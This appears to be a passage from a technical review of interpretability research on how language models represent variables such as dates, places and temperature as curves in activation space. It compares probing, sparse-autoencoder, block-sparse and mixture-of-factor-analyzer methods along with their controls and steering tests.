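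The clusters could have a simpler explanation, because the question always names the season of the right person's birthday. A model that didn't use any of the three dates would still have different activations after "spring" and after "fall", and these would form four clusters. The accuracies also support this explanation. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had the most distinct season clusters of all the models but chose the right person only 26 per cent of the time, which is less than the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three names. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the least distinct clusters and was right 83 per cent of the time. A question that doesn't name the season would be a better test.

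The quality of the fit doesn't reliably predict accuracy. The two correlated at 0.51 across the three Llama models that performed better than chance, but not at all across the three small models in the main analysis. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had the cleanest circle of dates but answered only 36 per cent of the questions about dates correctly.

### Noise in two dimensions

To test whether the model uses the dimensions SMDS picks out, the team added random noise to the first-layer activation at the last token of each date in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Noise in just two fitted dimensions lowered accuracy, and more noise lowered it further. The same kind of noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had at least about 100 dimensions.

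This shows that the fitted dimensions carry information the model depends on, but not that their circular layout matters. The last token of a date is usually the name of the month, and noise along any two directions that distinguish the months would disrupt the model's answers, however the months were arranged. Testing whether the circle matters requires a more specific change, such as moving a date from March to September along the ring and predicting which person the model will then name. Noise in later layers had a weaker effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens.

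### Learning the functions as well as the directions

SMDS is limited to the shapes on its list. With the Manifold Probe, a researcher has to specify the variable but not its shape. Alexander Modell, who also co-wrote the 2025 theory of why related values lie on curves, introduced the probe in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* in May 2026.

An ordinary linear probe tries to predict the value $z$ itself. This works badly for months on a circle, because the number of the month jumps from 12 back to 1 between neighbouring points. The cosine and sine of the month's angle, on the other hand, are easy to predict with weighted sums. The Manifold Probe searches for such functions. It chooses a function $f$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$ together, so as to minimize

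$$\sum_{i}\big(f(z_i)-w^{\top}x_i-b\big)^2+\lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2+\lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

$x_i$ is the activation for an example with the value $z_i$. The second term penalizes large weights. The third penalizes functions that bend sharply, which keeps $f$ from fitting noise. The function must average 0 over the data and have a variance of 1, because otherwise $f=0$ would give a perfect but useless solution. If $f(z)$ is fixed as $z$, shifted and rescaled, the result is the ordinary linear probe.

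After finding the function that is easiest to predict, $f_1$, the method looks for the next easiest that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. For each function $f_k$, a second regression finds the direction $u_k$ along which the activations change as $f_k$ changes:

$$\min_{u_k,\,c_k}\ \sum_i\lVert x_i-u_k f_k(z_i)-c_k\rVert^2$$

The estimated curve is then

$$\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+u_2f_2(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z)$$

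The weights $w$ generally differ from the direction $u_k$, because $u_k$ describes what the variable adds to the activation, while $w$ has to read a function and avoid interference from everything else in the activation.

This separation is exact only if the variable is independent of everything else the model represents, which release dates are not. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, songs, films and books are spread differently over the years, so part of the difference between a song and a book could end up in the curve for time.

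### Decades and states in Llama 2

Modell applied the probe to two of the data sets that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. One contains 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the other contains 17,381 places in the United States. The activations came from Llama 2 7B, and half of each data set served as the test set.

For time, the easiest function to predict was almost exactly the year, so the older linear probe had found the most readable function of the date, though not the only one. In layer 16, a combination of the first five functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with test $R^2$ values from 0.34 to 0.44. For places, three functions stood out, and the best was easier to predict than latitude or longitude. After a similar rotation of 32 functions, many of them picked out individual states.

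The result shows that a weighted sum can pick out many states, but it doesn't settle whether the model stores separate states or a continuous surface. The functions for states seem to support Gurnee and Tegmark's worry that a model might represent only which region a place belongs to. However, the rotation favors functions that are close to zero in most places, so it will tend to produce local patches even from a smooth map.

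### Steering a release date

Modell then tested whether the curve for time affects what Llama writes. He chose 200 works from each decade and prompted Llama about each work's release date. For a target year $z$ from 1950 to 2020, he added $100\,\phi(z)$ to the activation at the last token of the title and measured the probability that Llama would complete the prompt with a year within two years of the target.

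Steering raised this probability most at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by about layer 20. It also depended heavily on the target year. The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year at all, except when the target was in the 1950s.

Different target years shifted the answers towards different years, which a general disturbance of the model would not do. This is good evidence that the directions matter. The evidence for the curve is weaker, because the added vector is a hundred times the estimated contribution of the year, which takes the activation far from the curve. Modell compared steered runs with unsteered ones, but reports no comparison with a straight path or random directions.

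### Which controls each study used

| Control | Gurnee and Tegmark | Tiblias and colleagues | Modell |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | yes | yes | yes |
| Whole ranges of values held out | yes | no | no |
| Shuffled labels | no | yes | no |
| Random subspace | no | yes | no |
| Changes to the activations | single neurons | noise | steering towards a year |

Each control deals with a different mistake. Testing on new examples shows whether a probe has only memorized its training data. Shuffling the labels shows whether a method produces shapes where there is no pattern. A floor like Garg's is still needed to rule out that the pattern comes from the wording, because shuffling also breaks the link between a name and its location.

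Holding out whole ranges of values would be especially useful for the newer methods. One could fit the circle of dates without November and December, then check whether activations for those months land in the gap between October and January. If they do, the circle can't be only a product of the labels. Only interventions can show that the model uses the variable, and repeating the intervention on a random subspace of the same size helps show that the effect is specific.

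None of these controls helps when the researcher has guessed the wrong variable. A probe for the date can succeed even if the model uses something correlated with the date instead, such as the season or the style of a song. If nobody has labelled the variable the model uses, researchers can't train a probe for it. The work on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku stalled at first for this reason. Labels can also be impossible to assign. Tiblias and colleagues left out expressions such as "later" and "in the morning" because these have no exact position on any of the shapes they studied, though language models encounter them all the time.

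## Searching for variables nobody has named

Without labels, researchers can still look for curves in activations from ordinary text, but this is hard because one activation usually holds many variables at once. Suppose a model stores the weekday on one circle and the month on another, in separate planes. The activation for "a Monday in June" is then the sum of the Monday point and the June point. There are 7 × 12 = 84 such sums, so a method that groups similar activations could find 84 clusters without revealing either circle. A third variable with ten values would raise the number of sums to 840.

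Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation $x$ as

$$x=\sum_{i\in S}m_i,\qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i$$

where $\mathcal M_i$ is the curve or surface for variable $i$, $m_i$ is the current point on it, and $S$ is the small set of variables present. If every $\mathcal M_i$ is a straight ray from the origin, this is the linear picture of concepts as directions. The team treats the formula as a working hypothesis about real models.

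Older statistical methods for finding curves sort data points into groups, assuming that each point belongs to only one curve. An activation belongs to several curves at once, so Bhalla and colleagues group the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. The SAE has already split each activation into a few directions, and they then work out which directions belong to the same curve.

### Features that point the same way

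Engels and colleagues found the circles of weekdays, months and years in GPT-2 by grouping features with similar directions. But direction can be a poor guide to which features belong together. Suppose an SAE has seven features, each pointing from the centre of the weekday circle to one of the days. The cosine similarity is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart, so the features for Monday and Thursday point in almost opposite directions.

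The similarities rise if the features also share a component at right angles to the circle. With a shared component as long as the circle's radius, they become 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05. GPT-2's weekday features had such a component, which tracked how strongly the group was present. It probably helped the method find them, and a circle without one is easier to miss. An SAE could also represent the circle with two perpendicular features, one for each coordinate. Their similarity would be zero, the same as for two unrelated features.

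### Capture, shattering and dilution

The alternative is to look at when features fire, that is, when the SAE gives them a strength above zero. Features that share a curve may fire together or exclude each other, depending on how the SAE has divided up the curve. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish these cases:

| Case | Features used for the curve | Features active at one point | How they fire |
|---|---|---|---|
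| Capture | about as many as the dimensions the curve occupies | all of them | together |
| Shattering | many | one or a few | rarely at the same time |
| Dilution | many | a subset that overlaps with its neighbours' | some pairs together, others apart |

In capture, a small fixed set of features $S^*$ can rebuild every point on the curve to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert x_m-\sum_{i\in S^*}z_i(x_m)\,D_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

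Here $x_m$ is a point on the curve, $D_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is its strength. The features serve as axes, and their strengths give the point's position. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which each feature covers only part of the curve. The ten features for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku are an example of tiling.

The researchers prove that a dictionary can capture a curve lying in $k$ dimensions if $k$ features span exactly those dimensions and no two features in the dictionary have a cosine similarity larger than $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. For a circle, $k=2$ and the limit is one third, so the directions must be at least about 70 degrees apart. Seven features spaced around the circle break this rule. The proof also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active features, whereas a trained SAE chooses them in one quick step. So the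 theorem is no reason to expect SAEs to capture curves in practice.

They first tested the idea on artificial data. They placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions, and made each data point by adding points from four of them. They then trained SAEs with 512 features and varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, the SAEs shattered the shapes, and with many more they diluted them.

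They also trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, and examined known variables such as colour, temperature, age and the year. For each variable, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The reconstruction kept improving until the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which is the pattern called dilution. For the year, most of the SAEs had some features that followed the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that followed the decade.

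Dilution can make individual features misleading. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve, and a feature about extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither indicates a scale from cold to hot.

### Direct and indirect dependence

Features on the same curve should depend on each other, but features can also be correlated because of the topics people write about. To separate these cases, Bhalla and colleagues reduce each feature to $s_i=+1$ when it fires and $s_i=-1$ when it doesn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives a pattern of firing $s$ the probability

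$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_i s_j\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together once all the other features are known, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. It is zero exactly when neither feature helps predict the other, given all the rest.

An example with three features shows how this differs from correlation. Suppose one feature responds to office emails, one to weekdays and one to meeting rooms. The email feature has a coupling of 1 with each of the other two, so they are more likely to be on when it is on. The weekday and meeting-room features have a coupling of 0 with each other. All fields are 0, so each feature is on half the time.

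| What we know | Chance that the weekday feature is on |
|---|---|
| nothing | 50% |
| the meeting-room feature is on | 79% |
| the email feature is on | 88% |
| the email and meeting-room features are on | 88% |
| the email feature is on and the meeting-room feature is off | 88% |

The weekday and meeting-room features have a correlation of 0.58, so a method that grouped features by correlation might put them together. But once we know whether the text is an email, the meeting-room feature doesn't help us predict the weekday feature. An Ising model fitted to enough data from this example would have a coupling of zero between them.

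The example also shows two reasons why couplings remove only some of the effects of topic. First, if the SAE had no feature for emails, the model couldn't account for them, and the fitted coupling between weekdays and meeting rooms would be about 0.66. Second, the coupling between weekdays and emails stays at 1 because that dependence is direct, even though the two don't lie on one curve.

The search itself has four steps.

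1. Run the SAE on a large amount of text and record which features fire.
2. Fit the fields and couplings. An exact fit to 512 features would require a sum over $2^{512}$ patterns, so the researchers use an approximation that predicts each feature from all the others.
3. Group features with strong couplings. The sign doesn't matter, because features that capture a curve have positive couplings and features that shatter it have negative ones.
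4. Use principal component analysis to check that each group's activity occupies only a few dimensions.

The last step is necessary because dilution mixes positive and negative couplings, which blurs the boundaries between groups. Capture and shattering should both give clear groups, but SAEs trained on language models mostly dilute, which is the hardest case for the method.

### What the couplings found

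On the artificial data, the couplings formed groups that matched the known shapes, most clearly when about 8 to 16 SAE features could be active at once. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, and tested whether five measures of similarity would group the nine features correctly. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation both failed. The two clearest results came from the Ising couplings and from a much simpler measure, how often one feature fires when another does. Nine features from three unrelated variables are too few to show that the Ising model is worth the extra effort.

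They then ran the search on an SAE with 32,768 features. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they had already studied with labelled data. It also found a group they hadn't looked for, which tracks epistemic uncertainty in scientific text, or how much measurement error or imprecision a passage describes. They present this group as a source of hypotheses. They had shown that moving activations along the temperature curve shifted the model's predictions between words such as "cold" and "hot", but they report no such test for epistemic uncertainty.

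Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) mention in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they tried to recover curves from SAEs trained on vision models, using correlations and Ising-style couplings, "but without great success". They give no details, so the cause could be the data, the SAEs or the method. Their results on artificial data do support removing indirect dependence, which partial correlation does in a similar way to Ising couplings. When variables occurred independently, grouping by partial correlation recovered them with an average $R^2$ of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for another grouping method, ValuePCA. When the variables tended to occur together, the figures were 0.59 and 0.41.

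### How common curves can crowd out rare features

Grouping features can only find variables for which the SAE has features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether common curves might use up an SAE's features and leave few for rare concepts. They treat training as a choice of how many features $n_i$ to give each concept $i$, so as to minimize

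$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i n_i=N$$

Here $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $L_i$ is the loss on that concept and $N$ is the total number of features. A concept that is either present or absent needs one feature, and more don't help. If a concept lies along a curve, adding features lets each one cover a shorter stretch, which can lower the loss a little further. When the researchers trained small SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling until there were dozens of features.

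Suppose a curve is present in 10 per cent of activations, and the loss on it is $n^{-0.25}$ when the SAE uses $n$ features for it. Going from 100 features to 101 lowers the total loss by about 0.00008. A new feature that removes all the loss on a simple concept lowers the total more only if the concept appears in at least about one in 12,700 activations. For rarer concepts, dividing the curve again lowers the loss more.

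How bad this gets depends on two exponents. Suppose the frequency of the $i$th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, an SAE a thousand times as large would cover only about 160 times as many concepts. A single curve can cause such a shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a curve, an SAE with 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts.

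Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs, because nobody knows the two exponents. When they also varied the distance of the points from the centre, the loss stopped improving early and the SAE didn't tile the shape. Real activations may well vary in this way, since a concept can be present more or less strongly.

Even without crowding, SAEs tend to learn concepts roughly in order of frequency. That may be a problem for latent variables such as the hidden sum in a month question, because ordinary text contains few such questions.

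### Blocks of directions

Instead of regrouping features afterwards, one can train a tool whose units have several dimensions from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call theirs a block-sparse featurizer (BSF). It gives each concept $g$ a block $D_g$ of a few directions, and rebuilds an activation from a few blocks:

$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S}z_g D_g$$

The coordinates $z_g$ give a position within the block. In two of the three versions, the BSF computes coordinates for all the blocks, keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. The third version uses a penalty to switch blocks off. The BSF limits only the number of active blocks, so an activation can lie anywhere within an active block.

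The coordinates can also be negative, unlike the strengths in most SAEs. Two directions can therefore reach every point in a plane, including a whole circle centred on the origin, whereas with only positive strengths they would reach just the part of the plane between them.

On artificial data made by summing known shapes, the best-matching block recovered its shape with an average $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, depending on the version, while an ordinary SAE scored about 0.53. A method given the true structure scored 0.99. The data came from the formula that motivated the design, so the good result is unsurprising.

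Fel and colleagues also counted how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits, and much of the saving comes from having fewer active parts to list. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 blocks of three directions and uses ten of them. Identifying those ten blocks takes about 78 bits, while identifying 30 active directions out of 3,000 separate ones takes about 239. For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

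The real models in these tests all process or generate images, and as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published results for a BSF trained on a language model. In Goodfire's plain-language account, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest that visual concepts may be low-dimensional because images show three-dimensional scenes. That explanation wouldn't apply to text, and they expect that block sparsity won't suit every domain.

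Jerpelea and Ananthram independently tested one version of the method on 64 straight and 64 curved variables in 128 dimensions. The average $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE of the same size, and it didn't fall when variables tended to occur together. But the method split some shapes between two nearly perpendicular blocks. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this, and allowing more active blocks made it worse. Adding a rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for the same variable raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent. On real vision models, most features were still split across several blocks.

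### Regions instead of sums

For language models, there are results from a different method. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). Each region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a small set of directions $W_k$ along which its activations vary:

$$x=\mu_k+W_k z+\epsilon$$

where $z$ is a position within the region and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The team trained mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten directions each, on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and from Gemma-2-2B.

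Some regions are narrow. One contains uses of the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from government committees. Other regions cover a topic such as film genres, and a broad concept such as emotion spans several neighbouring regions. Among 670 regions the researchers checked, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent did so with all three. A curve may therefore be split across a row of regions, which researchers still have to join together.

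One test swapped parts of activations to change a chosen variable, such as the continent of a city. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Variable | SAE | MFA | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Language | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Country | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

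MFA does almost as well on the first three variables as distributed alignment search, which trains on the variable directly. But the test used labels to choose which parts of the mixture to swap, so it shows that MFA produces useful parts, not that it can find the variable without labels. The variable in the last row is the closest to a latent one, since the model has to work out which option is right. On that variable, MFA does far worse than distributed alignment search, and even principal components do better than MFA, at 74.3 per cent.

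Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving an activation towards the centre of a region. A language model judged whether the resulting text was fluent and matched the region's theme. MFA's median score was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although MFA did poorly in Llama's layer 8. A supervised steering method and prompting both worked better than MFA.

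The main weakness of MFA is that it assumes each activation comes from one region. In the example of weekdays and months, it would need up to 84 regions to represent what two circles represent together. On Fel and colleagues' artificial sums, MFA recovered individual shapes with an $R^2$ of 0.38. This rose to 0.88 when they let several regions contribute to the same activation, a change they describe as a heuristic. In Llama's layer 19, Bhalla and colleagues' MFA explained about 55 per cent of the variation, while their SAEs explained around 85 per cent or more.

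### Steering without labelled prompts

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* removes a different part of the human input. To fit a curve through the weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues had to label each prompt with its answer and specify that the days form a loop. The newer method trains an encoder $\varphi$, a network that turns each activation into a short list of numbers. The aim is that for any two activations $h$ and $h'$,

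$$\lVert\varphi(h)-\varphi(h')\rVert\approx d_H(p,p')$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the output distributions that the two activations lead to, and $d_H$ is the Hellinger distance. Two activations with similar outputs should therefore end up close together. A straight line between the encoded points corresponds to a curved path through the activations, and steering follows that path.

The researchers tested the method on the same questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. It reached the intended answer in all four tasks and made that answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as the better existing method did. On the way to that answer, the outputs stayed closer to the model's normal behaviour for weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but not for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. The method worked well only with all 4,096 numbers in an activation. Versions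 that used 64 principal components didn't give the same results.

The method needs no labels on the prompts, but someone must list the possible answers, such as the seven weekdays. So it can find the shape of an output variable only once someone has named that variable. If a month question involves a sum of 14, no suitable list exists for the sum, because the model never outputs it. Using the twelve months would pull sums of 2, 14 and 26 together, since all three give February.

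### Names, causal tests and repeated runs

A search returns a group of features, a block or a region, and a person still has to decide what it represents. People usually read the texts that produce the strongest activity and look for what they share. This is easier for temperature than for a partial result in a calculation, which may appear in texts with nothing obvious in common. One could test the search methods on variables that earlier work has already established, by running them on month questions or wrapped text without supplying the sum or the character count. The groups that Bhalla and colleagues describe are easier cases, since text usually states a temperature or a colour outright. Political bias and epistemic uncertainty are closer to latent variables, because a passage can express either without naming it.

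Naming a variable also doesn't show that the model uses it. Causal tests can check this, and some have been run on image models. Fel and colleagues found a block for pretzels in the image generator SDXL, moved through it point by point, and got pretzels with different twists and knots. Jerpelea and Ananthram deleted blocks in vision models and saw effects, but they often had to delete several at once because the concept was spread over them. A comparable test for epistemic uncertainty in a language model would move an activation along the curve and check whether the model then describes a measurement as more or less precise.

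Results can also differ between training runs. In their toy experiment, Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs that differed only in their random starting values. The BSFs recovered straight segments, spheres, helices and tori almost every time, but they captured other shapes whole in some runs and split them in others. Every shape appeared in a single block in at least one run, so repeating the training helps. With a real model, though, researchers wouldn't know which run had recovered a given shape correctly.

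Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs of different designs had quite different features, but their responses to points on a known curve agreed closely. This suggests the curves are more stable than the features. However, the researchers chose those curves in advance, so the comparison doesn't show that two independent searches would find the same ones.

### Whether the units match the model's own

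A tool that looks for blocks will describe everything in blocks. Using three-dimensional blocks, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some blocks held up to three unrelated straight-line variables. A reader could easily mistake such a block for one three-dimensional concept. The same mistake could inflate the estimate that visual concepts have two to four dimensions, although blocks that split a concept would lower it. The researchers tried giving a BSF blocks of different sizes so that each variable could have a block that fit, but none of the four training methods they tested matched variables to blocks correctly.

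The same network can also look different depending on the unit of analysis. In the vision model InceptionV1, researchers first found neurons that each detect curved lines at certain orientations, and later found SAE features that do the same. Fel and colleagues recovered all the orientations in one block, which contains a circle for the full 360 degrees and weaker patterns that repeat every 180 and 120 degrees. This structure explains why some of the neurons respond again when the line turns by 180 degrees. The neurons may still be the right unit, because later layers might read them separately. Finding out would take interventions, such as changing the position in the block and checking whether this affects later layers as a single quantity.

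*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods without assuming any particular shape. The researchers picked random points from each method's representation of a concept such as animals, steered a language model towards them, and checked whether the resulting text stayed on the concept and covered its full range. Subspaces with their own centre did better than single directions or subspaces through the origin, mostly because of the location of the centre rather than the directions around it. Fitted curves did about as well as the best methods, but the researchers could use them only for ordered concepts such as days and years.

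The tests of MFA gave similar evidence for some variables. In Gemma, using only the centres of the regions left accuracy about the same for changing a city's continent, language or country, but reduced it from 80 to 39 per cent for multiple-choice positions. A method can therefore score well on facts about cities without describing how activations vary within a region, even though that variation seems to encode multiple-choice position, which depends more on computation.
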